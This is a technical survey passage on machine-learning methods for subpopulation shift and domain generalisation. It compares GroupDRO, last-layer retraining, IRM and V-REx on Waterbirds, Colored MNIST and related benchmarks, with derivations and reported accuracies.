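# How invariance-based and data-augmentation methods perform under subpopulation shift

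## Groups, worst-group accuracy and methods that use group labels

Waterbirds is an image dataset for testing whether a classifier has learned to recognise an object or only its background. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, nearly all waterbirds appear against water and nearly all landbirds against land, so a classifier can score well by using the background alone, but it then fails on the few birds that appear against the other background. This is an example of subpopulation shift, in which the kinds of example are the same in use as in training but their proportions differ, so errors on the kinds that were rare in training can matter more. Many training methods try to address this problem. Invariance methods penalise differences in how a model behaves across parts of the training data, augmentation methods train it on blends of examples, and group-aware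 methods use labels that mark which kind each example belongs to. Group-aware methods use the most information, so researchers usually compare invariance and augmentation methods against them.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of each type of bird on the matching background and 5% on the other, which created four groups of very unequal size.

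| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

(Some later papers attach these counts to the wrong groups. The original paper names waterbirds on land as the group of 56.)

A classifier that uses only the background, labeling every land scene "landbird" and every water scene "waterbird", is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It misclassifies all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues spread each type of bird evenly over the two backgrounds in the test set, so the same classifier gets only half of the test images right.

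Real networks do better than that, but by less than their average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way until it classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, and 60.0% on the worst group.

### Shifting proportions

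In Waterbirds the type of bird is the label, which the classifier should predict, and the background is the spurious attribute, a feature that goes with the label in training but does not determine it. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the attribute. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training and test data as two mixtures of the same groups:

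P_train = Σ_g α_g P_g  and  P_test = Σ_g β_g P_g

P_g is the distribution of examples inside group g, α_g is the group's share of the training data and β_g its share of the test data. Subpopulation shift means that the shares change while each P_g stays as it was. On Waterbirds the training shares are about 73%, 4%, 1% and 22%. (SubpopBench, the benchmark in the same paper, runs twenty methods on twelve datasets.)

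Nobody knows the test shares in advance, so the natural aim is a model that holds up under all of them. That sounds like an infinite number of requirements, but it comes down to one. Let R_g be the model's risk on group g, meaning its expected loss there. Its risk on the test data is then Σ_g β_g R_g, a weighted average of the group risks. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight sits on the worst group. Hence

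max over all β of Σ_g β_g R_g = max over g of R_g

and the model that is safest against every reweighting is the one with the lowest risk on its worst group. If the loss is simply 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the argument carries over to accuracy. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is the lowest accuracy that any change of proportions can produce. For the background-only classifier it is 0%, and a test set made up of waterbirds on land would bring it about.

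Optimising for the worst group is cautious, since a test set may never consist entirely of the hardest group. Sagawa and colleagues defend this aim by comparing it with other forms of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst loss over a set of possible test distributions. If the set contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, the model can end up prepared for very implausible ones. Using groups limits the set to shifts that someone has reason to worry about, but it requires someone to name the relevant attribute beforehand.

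The argument also assumes that the distribution within each group is the same in training and test. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, distinguishes subpopulation shift from domain generalisation, where the test data come from a source absent from training. One of its tasks is to find tumour tissue in slides from a hospital that supplied no training slides. In the notation above, the new hospital is a P_g with α_g = 0. Reweighting the training data cannot produce this distribution, and a low risk on the worst training group does not guarantee a low risk at the new hospital.

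Domain shift and subpopulation shift often occur together. In the WILDS task of classifying land use from satellite images, an ordinary model correctly classified 69.1% of African images from the training years and 32.3% of those from 2016 or later. The images themselves must have changed, because a change in Africa's share of the test images would not affect accuracy within Africa.

### Groups and environments

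Invariance methods divide the training data into environments and compare the model across them. An environment is a subset that the method treats as one data source, such as the images from one camera. It may or may not coincide with a group. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind the GAP* that the spurious attribute itself is sometimes called the "environment".

How someone draws the environments decides what an invariance method can detect. V-REx (variance risk extrapolation), for example, adds the variance of the environments' risks to the training loss. Take the background-only classifier again, with its error rate as the risk:

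- If each of the four groups is an environment, the risks are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Their variance is 0.25, the largest possible.
- If all land images form one environment and all water images another, the risks are 56/3,554 = 1.6% and 184/1,241 = 14.8%. The variance drops to about 0.004.
- If a random split makes the two environments, both risks are close to 5% and the variance is close to zero. The penalty then gives the model no reason to stop using the background.

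The classifier and the images are identical in all three cases. The user's choice of groups or environments matters just as much for IRM (invariant risk minimisation), which seeks features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment, and for GroupDRO, a group-aware method described below. Koh and colleagues remark that both methods rely heavily on this choice.

### CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI

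Most comparisons use three other datasets alongside Waterbirds. Unlike Waterbirds, these consist of examples collected for other purposes, and the imbalance was already in the data.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, including 162,770 for training, and the task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images.

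CivilComments contains comments on online news articles, and the task is to classify each comment as toxic or not. Each of eight identities that a comment can mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White) is paired with each of the two labels, which gives sixteen overlapping groups. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 of the 133,782 test comments. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, point out that a second version in use merges the eight identities into a single attribute and so has only four groups. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

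MultiNLI contains 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). Contradictions make up 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word and 30.0% of the pairs without one. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation word and follows from the first.

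### From ordinary training to GroupDRO

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the n training examples. If group g has n_g examples and an average training loss of R̂_g, ERM minimises Σ_g (n_g/n) R̂_g, so small groups get little weight. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight.

Reweighting gives every group the same weight. Idrissi and colleagues do this through sampling, so that each batch contains, in expectation, equally many training examples from every group. A given image of a waterbird on land is then drawn about 62 times as often as a given image of a landbird on land. Multiplying each example's loss by the inverse of its group's frequency has the same effect in expectation. The effect of reweighting fades in a network that fits all its training data, so it is usually combined with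 early stopping (ending training before the fit is perfect) or a strong penalty on large network weights.

Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding data. Before training, it randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which for Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of 4,795 images. Idrissi and colleagues nevertheless got 89.1% worst-group accuracy from subsampling, compared with 87.6% from reweighting. Their network had already been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but they still take the result as a sign that either the benchmarks are too easy or reweighting makes poor use of the extra data.

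Reweighting and subsampling fix the balance in advance, on the assumption that the smallest group is the one in need of help. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) uses the losses themselves. Earlier researchers had proposed it for shifts in labels and in data sources; Sagawa and colleagues applied it to networks large enough to fit all their training data, and gave it a new training algorithm. The objective of GroupDRO is the worst-group criterion applied to the training data:

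minimise over θ the value of max over g of R̂_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. By the argument about mixtures, this equals minimising Σ_g q_g R̂_g(θ) against the worst possible choice of group weights q. The algorithm therefore adjusts θ and q in turn, starting from equal weights:

1. Draw an example from some group g and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's weight q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size.
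3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, with the example's gradient multiplied by q_g.

Suppose there are two groups with losses of 2.0 and 0.1, and η is 0.1. After a round of one draw from each group, the weights move from 0.50 and 0.50 to about 0.55 and 0.45. If the losses stayed constant for ten rounds, the weights would be about 0.87 and 0.13. In practice the harder group's loss falls as its weight rises, and the weight then stops growing. Sagawa and colleagues measured a running time within 5% of ordinary training for the same number of passes over the data.

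The shape of the loss determines whether changing the weights during training can achieve anything that well-chosen fixed weights cannot. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped), some fixed weighting always has the GroupDRO solution among its minimisers. Neural networks have no such guarantee. The paper gives a counterexample with two data points, in which GroupDRO finds a compromise solution with a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a solution that fits one point and leaves the other with a loss of 1.0.

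In their experiments, the gap between fixed, equal group weights and GroupDRO varied considerably by dataset. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% with fixed weights and 91.4% with GroupDRO on Waterbirds, 83.3% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 64.8% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, fixed weights did slightly worse than ERM, which reached 66.4%. Idrissi and colleagues found the same exception, with GroupDRO beating the next best method on MultiNLI by 8.4 points. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that negation words occur in only about 7% of the pairs, so the spurious correlation is mild and full balancing sacrifices a lot to remove it.

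Models tend to overfit small groups more than large ones. In one GroupDRO model on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, to give small groups more weight in training. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. They also tested the method with poorly chosen groups on CelebA, replacing gender with "wearing lipstick" and adding four unrelated attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four real groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when gender was used and 37.8% for ERM.

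### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is instead based on the view that poor worst-group accuracy comes from the network's last layer, which combines the learned features into a decision. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and then tested it on birds against plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds scored 38.4% on the normal images but 94% on the grey ones. Both networks had evidently learned what the birds look like, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

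So DFR leaves the features alone and replaces that layer:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. From the validation set, keep all examples of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from every other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set. This is logistic regression on the frozen features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant features to zero.
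5. Repeat with ten different random samples and average the resulting weights.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues use one half of the validation set to tune it, then refit on the whole set.

Hill and colleagues investigated why retraining the last layer helps. They first suspected that the geometry of the features explained it, but their experiments did not support this. The benefit depended on group balance, since retraining did not improve on ERM when the retraining data had the same group proportions as the training data. DFR is thus similar to subsampling, applied to one layer. It also has an advantage on Waterbirds that it would lack elsewhere. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds in the validation set to get stable measurements, so it contains over a hundred waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.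 They warn that a validation set in practice would probably be as skewed as the training set.

### Labels needed and scores reached

The methods differ in where they need group labels, and comparisons of their scores should account for this. The worst-group accuracies below come from the reference table in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), except those for subsampling, which come from Idrissi and colleagues.

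| Method | Group labels in training set | Group labels in validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | no | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Reweighting | yes | to choose the model | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling | yes | to choose the model | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| GroupDRO | yes | to choose the model | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 |
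| DFR | no | to fit the last layer and tune it | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports nearly the same figures for GroupDRO: 90.6% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 69.0% on CivilComments. GroupDRO's MultiNLI score also still stands out, since *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports scores no higher than the low 70s for most methods of this kind.

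However, recent papers do not always report new experiments. The first three GroupDRO scores in the table are identical to those from 2019, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) states that it copied its GroupDRO numbers from earlier papers without retraining. When Idrissi and colleagues reran GroupDRO on Waterbirds, they got 87.1% ± 3.4 points, so gaps of two or three points between the group-aware methods mean little. A new comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), found that GroupDRO improved average accuracy over the groups more than DFR did on most of its datasets, but took longer to converge.

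Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels helped much more in the validation set than in the training set. They chose each method's settings, including when to stop training, either by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels, or by average accuracy, which does not. Choosing by average accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy over the four datasets by 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for GroupDRO, 15.6 for ERM and 17.2 for reweighting. When every method could use validation group labels, GroupDRO averaged 80.5%, and the best method that ignored groups in training, which reweighted only the classes, averaged 76.2%. Even ERM reached 79.7% on CelebA when tuned for the worst group, compared with 46.9% in the table.

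## V-REx and IRM on Colored MNIST

The group-aware methods above all need someone to label the spurious attribute in at least part of the data. V-REx and IRM need only a record of which environment each training example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced IRM and, with it, Colored MNIST, a task for testing whether this weaker information is enough to make a model ignore a spurious attribute. They took MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and processed each image in four steps:

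1. Give the image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the label that the model has to predict.
3. Set a colour code equal to the final label, then flip the code with a probability of 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

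The shape of the digit therefore matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time at test. A model that uses colour alone is more accurate in training than one that uses shape alone, but misclassifies 90% of the test images.

Each environment contains all four groups, one for each combination of label and colour. Colour depends only on the final label, so the digits within a group follow the same distribution in every environment, and only the groups' shares change. This makes Colored MNIST a pure but extreme case of subpopulation shift. If the two training environments are the same size, the groups whose colour and label disagree make up 15% of the training data and 90% of the test data.

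### IRM and its gradient penalty

IRM treats a model as two parts, a representation Φ that turns an image into features and a classifier w that turns the features into a prediction. The requirement that one classifier be optimal in every environment then becomes a constraint:

minimise over Φ and w the sum Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being a minimiser of R_e(w'∘Φ) over all classifiers w', for every environment e

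For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint holds exactly when the expected label, given the features, is the same in every environment. Colour violates it because 80% of images with colour code 1 have label 1 in one environment and 90% do in the other. Shape satisfies it because, in each environment, 75% of images whose shape indicates label 1 have that label.

Each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the whole problem very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues arrived at a practical version as follows:

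1. They replaced the constraint with a penalty on how far w is from optimal in each environment.
2. They needed a measure of that distance. For a linear classifier and squared error, the obvious one is the distance between w and the environment's own best classifier. But as the representation's weight on the spurious feature shrinks towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, so this penalty jumps at exactly the solution one wants. They instead measured how badly w violates the equations that define the least-squares solution, which gives a smooth penalty.
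3. They fixed w. Otherwise a model could shrink its features and enlarge w, which leaves the predictions unchanged but sends the penalty to zero. For linear models they proved that the single number w = 1 is enough, so Φ becomes the entire model.
4. They observed that the penalty is then the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w, which also makes sense for other losses.

The result is IRMv1, the version that nearly all experiments use:

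minimise over Φ the sum Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (∂R_e(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero when scaling the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the risk in that environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the task by coding the label, shape and colour as +1 or −1 and using half the squared error as the loss. If the model outputs c times the colour, the derivative is c(c − ρ_e), where ρ_e is the average product of colour and label in environment e. ρ_e is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, so only c = 0 makes both derivatives zero. For shape, the average product is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 also removes the penalty.

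### MM-REx and V-REx

V-REx comes from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, who began with distributionally robust optimisation. As with groups, minimising the worst environment's risk covers only mixtures of the training environments, and in any such mixture on Colored MNIST, colour still agrees with the label at least 80% of the time. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) goes beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights. For m environments, it minimises

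max of Σ_e λ_e R_e over all weights with Σ_e λ_e = 1 and every λ_e ≥ λ_min

The maximum puts the smallest permitted weight, λ_min, on every environment except the worst, which receives the remaining 1 − (m − 1)λ_min. The objective is therefore

(1 − mλ_min) · max_e R_e + λ_min · Σ_e R_e

With λ_min = 0, this is worst-environment training, which is GroupDRO with environments instead of groups. As λ_min approaches minus infinity, the objective stays finite only for models with equal risks in all environments.

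Negative weights have a concrete meaning here. Risk is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of risks is the risk on the distribution with the same weights. Take a weight of 8 on the environment where colour agrees 80% of the time and −7 on the one where it agrees 90% of the time. In the combination, colour agrees with the label 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 10% of the time, which is the test environment. MM-REx with λ_min = −7 thus guards against the test distribution, although no mixture of the training environments comes near it. (Elsewhere, negative weights can produce negative probabilities, and then no real dataset corresponds to the combination.)

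V-REx uses the variance of the risks instead:

minimise β · Var(R_1, ..., R_m) + Σ_e R_e

A β of zero gives ordinary training with equal weight on each environment, and a very large β forces the risks to be equal. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx, but they did not derive it from the extrapolation argument. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) noted this gap and proposed penalising the standard deviation instead of the variance, which they showed to be equivalent to MM-REx for a suitable penalty weight. With two environments, the MM-REx objective exactly equals the mean risk plus (1 − 2λ_min) times the standard deviation. Squaring the deviation, as V-REx does, weakens the penalty when the risks are close together and strengthens it when they are far apart.

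### Colour or shape: a worked example

Suppose a model can predict the label from either colour or shape, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Predicting from colour has a risk of 0.2 in one training environment and 0.1 in the other. Predicting from shape has a risk of 0.25 in both.

| Quantity to minimise | Colour rule | Shape rule | Lower for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the risks (ERM) | 0.30 | 0.50 | colour |
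| Worst environment's risk | 0.20 | 0.25 | colour |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | shape |
| V-REx, β = 50 | 0.425 | 0.50 | colour |
| V-REx, β = 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | shape |
| Worst (colour, label) group's risk | 1.00 | 0.25 | shape |

The colour rule's risks lie 0.05 on either side of their mean, so their variance is 0.0025. V-REx favours shape over colour when 0.30 + 0.0025β exceeds 0.50, which requires β above 80. Some papers write the formula with the mean of the risks instead of their sum, which lowers the threshold to 40, so values of β from different papers may not be comparable. The threshold also depends on which rules are available. A rule that predicts label 1 only when colour and shape both indicate it has risks of 0.225 and 0.175, and V-REx favours shape over this rule only when β exceeds 160.

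MM-REx switches from colour to shape at λ_min = −0.5. There, the most extreme combination weights the 80% environment by 1.5 and the 90% environment by −0.5, so colour agrees with the label 75% of the time, as often as shape does.

IRM cannot separate the two rules with this loss. In both environments, the best way to use colour is to guess the label that matches it, so the colour rule satisfies IRM's constraint. IRM needs a loss that also reflects how confident the prediction should be, such as cross-entropy.

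Arjovsky and colleagues state that, under mild conditions, the solution of worst-environment training is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' risks. The method fails here because no such average makes colour less useful than shape. The same algorithm succeeds when it is given the four groups. The shape rule is wrong on 25% of the images in every group, while the colour rule is wrong on every image in two of them. Equal group weights would already be enough, since the colour rule's average error over the groups is 50%. On this task, V-REx therefore has an advantage over GroupDRO only when GroupDRO receives environments and not groups.

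### The original scores and how they were tuned

Krueger and colleagues trained networks on the actual images and reported these accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Worst-environment training | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

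The results follow the same pattern as the worked example. The three invariance methods lose about 16 points of training accuracy, but their test accuracy comes within seven points of that of a network trained on images without colour. Their ranking means little because IRM's test accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

These scores depend on hyperparameters tuned on the test set. Krueger and colleagues reused the settings from the IRM paper and changed only the penalty. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments, but chose the ERM settings arbitrarily. The results therefore show that the penalties can work with some settings, but not that anyone could find those settings without test data. When Kamath and colleagues picked an IRMv1 model by its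 training objective, its test loss was notably worse than that of a model that always outputs zero. V-REx scored only 52.1%, level with ERM, on a benchmark where settings were chosen using the training environments.

The timing of the penalty is one of the most sensitive settings. Krueger and colleagues got their best results by raising the penalty weight sharply after about 100 passes over the data. If the penalty is strong from the start, it pushes the network towards a constant output before it has learned any useful features. If it comes late, the network has begun to memorise individual images. Memorisation brings the loss close to zero in every environment, which leaves little variance in the risks or IRM gradient to penalise. In their experiments, training with ERM alone for long enough made both penalties very small. A network large enough to fit all its training data can therefore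 satisfy either penalty while still relying on colour.

The optimisation scheme also matters. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022)<!-- --> compares two versions of IRMv1, labelled PM and ALM, on two variants of Colored MNIST.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reports a loss of 0.69 on both training and test data with PM, the same loss a classifier gets by assigning every image a probability of one half. With ALM, the test loss was also 0.69 on one variant but fell to 0.47 on the other, compared with 0.73 for ERM.

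### Covariate shift and unequal noise

V-REx penalises differences in risk between training environments, whatever their cause. This helps under covariate shift, where some inputs become more or less common but the label depends on them as before. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differ in this way. One variant changes the balance between the two classes (which also changes the label proportions), another the balance between particular digits, and the third the balance between two versions of each colour. V-REx beat IRM on all three.

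A random search tested 340 hyperparameter combinations at each level of imbalance to check whether poor settings explained IRM's results. Under strong imbalance, IRM never did better than chance. V-REx did so in 4.4% of trials with class imbalance, 23.7% with digit imbalance and 2.0% with colour imbalance. V-REx can therefore work where IRM does not, but most random settings failed for both.

The difference comes from the methods' objectives. IRM's condition concerns only how the label depends on the features, so it can hold regardless of how often each input occurs. A small model trained with IRM can therefore fit inputs that are rare in the pooled data poorly. If those inputs are common in one environment, the model's risk is higher there than in the others, and V-REx penalises the difference.

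The same sensitivity is harmful when one environment has noisier labels. If label noise in the worked example were 25% in one training environment and 15% in the other, with colour agreeing with the label as before, the shape rule's risks would be 0.25 and 0.15. Their variance, 0.0025, equals the colour rule's, but their sum is higher, so the colour rule would have the lower V-REx objective at every value of β.

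Krueger and colleagues analysed this failure in a regression task from the IRM paper. In its simplest form, a cause X₁ produces the target Y = X₁ + noise, and the target produces an effect X₂ = Y + noise. A model predicts Y as aX₁ + bX₂. If s₁, s_Y and s₂ are the variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y and X₂, its mean squared error is

(a + b − 1)² s₁ + (b − 1)² s_Y + b² s₂

If only s₂ differs between environments, the errors are equal only when b = 0, and a = 1 is then best, which is the causal rule. If only s_Y differs, equal errors require b = 1, and a = 0 is then best. In that case, V-REx with a large β predicts the target entirely from its own effect. IRM avoids this problem because the expected value of Y given X₁ is the same in every environment, however much noise there is.

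Consistent with this, when the noise in the target varied, the squared error in the weights on the effect variables was 19.15 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM in one setting. When the noise in the effects varied instead, both errors were below 0.01. Subtracting the variance of each environment's target from its risk did not solve the problem. In simulated robot-control tasks with both covariate shift and unequal noise, V-REx outperformed IRM and ERM, so which of the two has more influence depends on the task.

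### When equal risks identify the causes

Krueger and colleagues proved two theorems about models with the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal in all environments. Both theorems use a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and some noise. They assume that

- the inputs include all direct causes of the label,
- the environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, meaning changes to the inputs' equations, and
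- the label is equally hard to predict from its causes at every input.

The first theorem covers linear equations with normally distributed noise and squared error. If, for every input variable, there are environments that fix it at three different values, a model with equal risk in all environments must have the coefficients of the label's own equation. The proof is by contradiction. If a variable had a wrong coefficient, equal risks would require each value at which an environment fixes it to solve the same quadratic equation. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so the three values cannot all give equal risk.

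The second theorem does not assume linearity, but it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs and a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a loss that only the true probabilities minimise. Under these conditions, the model must predict the label's true distribution given its causes. If it were wrong at some input, its risk would be higher in an environment that always produces that input. The theorem requires infinitely many environments, and Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight into the principle.

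For IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues proved a result for linear models that allows the environments to differ in noise level and the observed inputs to be a scrambled combination of causes and other variables. The result requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently diverse environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation, so d = 100 and r = 50 would require more than 52. They conjectured that far fewer often suffice, as on Colored MNIST, but had no corresponding theorem for nonlinear models.

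### Proofs that the penalties can fail

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many environments IRM needs. In their model, all features have normally distributed noise, and their means depend on the label. This dependence is the same in every environment for the invariant features but varies by environment for d_e other features. If the observed data are a linear function of these features and the number of environments E is greater than d_e, the optimal IRM solution uses only the invariant features. If E is at most d_e and the environments' means for the other features are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the IRM constraint but uses non-invariant features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

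A combination of the non-invariant features must have the same optimal coefficient in every environment to appear invariant. This imposes one linear equation per environment on d_e unknowns, so a solution exists whenever d_e is at least the number of environments. Colored MNIST is an easy case by this standard because it has two environments and only one spurious feature, whereas the background of a photograph can vary in many more ways.

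For nonlinear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that ignores the non-invariant features near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. The fraction of training inputs on which it uses them shrinks exponentially with d_e, the number of such features. With 100 features and one choice of the construction's parameter, the bound on that fraction is exp(−12.5), or about four in a million. The IRM penalty is therefore tiny, but in a test environment far enough from the training ones, the model behaves like ERM on nearly all inputs. If the correlations reverse there strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%.

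Both results extend to V-REx. In the linear case, if the environments also have equal noise, a model that depends on non-invariant features can have the same risk in every environment and a lower objective than the best invariant predictor at every penalty weight. In the nonlinear case, the same constructed model keeps the variance of the error rates across environments tiny. These proofs show that bad solutions exist and that the objectives do not rule them out, but they do not show that gradient-based training finds them.

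Kamath and colleagues found a failure in their reduced version of Colored MNIST that adding more environments does not fix. They set the label noise to 10% and let colour disagree with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, which makes shape the stronger signal in training. At test, colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. "Linear IRM" is the problem that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty weight grows. The losses below are half the squared error.

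| Model | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM relies on colour more than ERM does. It requires only that rescaling the predictor's output would not reduce the loss, a weaker condition than requiring each feature value to have the same expected label across environments. The shape predictor and the constant zero satisfy this condition, but so do two predictors that mix shape and colour, and one of these has the lowest training loss of the four. Adding environments in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time does not change this result. In networks trained on the images, IRMv1 and ERM performed about equally. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately.

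V-REx does not fail in this example if β is large enough to make the risks equal. Only the rate of disagreement differs between the environments, and the risk is linear in that rate. A model with equal risks at 20% and 25% therefore has the same risk at every rate, including 50%, where colour carries no information and the shape predictor is the best possible. The argument depends on constant label noise, which V-REx also needs in the regression task.

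Even the full IRM constraint can select the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues constructed a task with two invariant predictors, one whose loss is constant and one whose loss varies by environment. If the second has lower loss in the training environments, IRM selects it, although its worst-case loss is higher. Requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment would select the right one, but this is impossible when label proportions differ between environments. Sampling error can also make IRM fail. In a task where IRM finds the shape predictor from exact probabilities, shifting those probabilities by at most half a percentage point left the constant zero predictor as the only solution to linear IRM. A moderate penalty weight can tolerate such errors, but there was no principled way to choose it.

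Later work has changed the penalties but largely kept these limits. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* proposes an alternative called MRI. Its better version reached test losses of 0.64 and 0.29 on the two Colored MNIST variants, close to the 0.58 and 0.24 of the "oracle" reference model. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, showed that IRMv1 penalises a squared form of total variation, a signal-processing measure of how much a function changes, and that V-REx is a close variant. They proposed penalising absolute changes instead, which favours risks that stay constant across environments. Their requirements for generalising to new environments still include "extendability of the training environment set", an assumption about how training environments relate to unseen ones.

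## V-REx on DomainBed and OoD-Bench

V-REx reached 68.7% on Colored MNIST with settings tuned on the test set. Two benchmark suites, DomainBed and OoD-Bench, test V-REx under stated tuning rules, on photographs as well as coloured digits.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed because researchers had been testing new methods with different datasets, networks and tuning rules. The first version compared nine algorithms. The conference version (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compares fourteen, including V-REx, which the first version left out.

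### How DomainBed works

DomainBed tests domain generalisation, so the test environment supplies no training data. It uses seven image datasets, each divided into environments (which it calls domains):

| Dataset | What differs between environments | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | how often colour agrees with the label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | rotation of the digit, from 0° to 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
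| VLCS | which of four photo collections the image is from | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | art, cartoon, photo or sketch | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product image or real photo | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | location of the wildlife camera | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | six styles, from quick drawings to real photos | 586,575 | 345 |

In every dataset except Colored MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expect the environment to change the images but not how an image relates to its label.

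The procedure is the same for every algorithm:

1. Hold out one environment for testing and train on the rest. Each environment takes a turn as the test environment.
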